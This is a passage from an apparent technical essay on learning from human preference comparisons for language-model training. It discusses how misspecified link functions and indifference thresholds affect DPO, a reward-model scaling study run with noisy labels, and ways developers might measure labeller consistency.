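and increase c to make the logistic assumption more wrong. This formula also describes forced choices by a person who follows Rao and Kupper's model with β = 4 and threshold c, and who guesses at random when undecided. With c = 1.5, that person picks the better response 56% of the time at a gap of 1 and 94% at a gap of 2. The experiments therefore also show how ignoring an indifference threshold affects DPO.

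With 1,000 simulated comparisons, all methods did well at c = 0. DPO's reward fell as c increased, and orthogonalisation did best at every value. The second test used a language model with 600 million parameters, trained on 5,000 prompts, with another model's scores as the true rewards. DPO again got worse as c increased. The new methods were more robust, and a practical version of ranking was the most stable of them. This test had only four runs and no human labels.

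The method still requires that the model can represent the target policy and that the same link applies to every pair. Labellers may differ in consistency if they share the same tastes and receive pairs at random, since the average of their links is also an increasing curve. But the method does not cover a chemist whose noise depends on the molecules being compared. If the noise can vary between pairs in any way that keeps the better response more likely to be chosen, the answers show only which response is better, not the relative sizes of the gaps between responses. The method also cannot remove a consistent bias.

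### Noise that averages out

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers to score 300 pairs of responses for each of 1,000 prompts. They then drew noisy labels from the logistic link with β = 1, and 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from the noise-free ones. Two labellers with this much noise would agree between 55% and 66% of the time, less often than the experts who agreed 71.4% of the time.

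They trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used each one to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses. With the best number of responses, the gain in true reward grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, with or without noise. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation without noise and 95.1% with it. Growth as log M fitted the noisy data slightly better, at 95.4%, but the difference was too small to tell the two curves apart. They trained the largest reward model only on noise-free labels.

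Aouad and colleagues suggest that noisy labels require more comparisons before the errors average out and the predicted curve becomes clear. If gains grow slowly with the number of comparisons, M, the noise would reduce them only slightly. For example, if 33.6% of labels flipped at random regardless of the pair, 300,000 of them would be as informative as about 32,000 clean ones, but with gains exactly proportional to √(log M), the loss would be only 9%. The reported fits do not measure this loss, because they show how closely the gains follow a curve, not its height.

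The labels also came from the same link function that the training loss assumed, and their errors were independent, so the study does not show that misspecification or bias is harmless.

### What carries over from low-dimensional optimisation

The results about individual answers also apply to training language models. Comparisons determine utility only relative to noise, a third answer ("the same") reveals the threshold, and consistent bias does not average out. Large datasets make some estimates much more precise. If 10% of 100,000 answers are "the same", the 95% interval for the underlying share is 9.8% to 10.2%, far narrower than the interval for an extruder operator. With many labellers, however, that share is an average over people whose thresholds may differ.

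Results about choosing questions, including regret bounds that depend on choosing informative pairs, do not apply to a fixed dataset. An optimiser can correct a wrong ranking by comparing its leading candidates directly, but a policy trained on a fixed dataset produces new responses that no labeller has compared. Each response in the scaling study also appeared in only one pair, so there were no loops of comparisons that could directly reveal a wrong one. The only check is the network's tendency to give similar responses similar rewards.

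Developers who can still collect labels have more options. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, derive a rule for choosing which comparisons to pay for so that confidence intervals are as narrow as the budget allows. The method permits ties and assumes no particular link function, but it ranks finished models rather than training them. Developers collecting training data could cheaply ask labellers some questions twice. Repeating a thousand questions, fewer than 1% of the number in HH-RLHF, would measure to within about three percentage points how often labellers give the same answer both times. If different people also judged the same pairs, developers could estimate how much of the disagreement comes from differences in taste.
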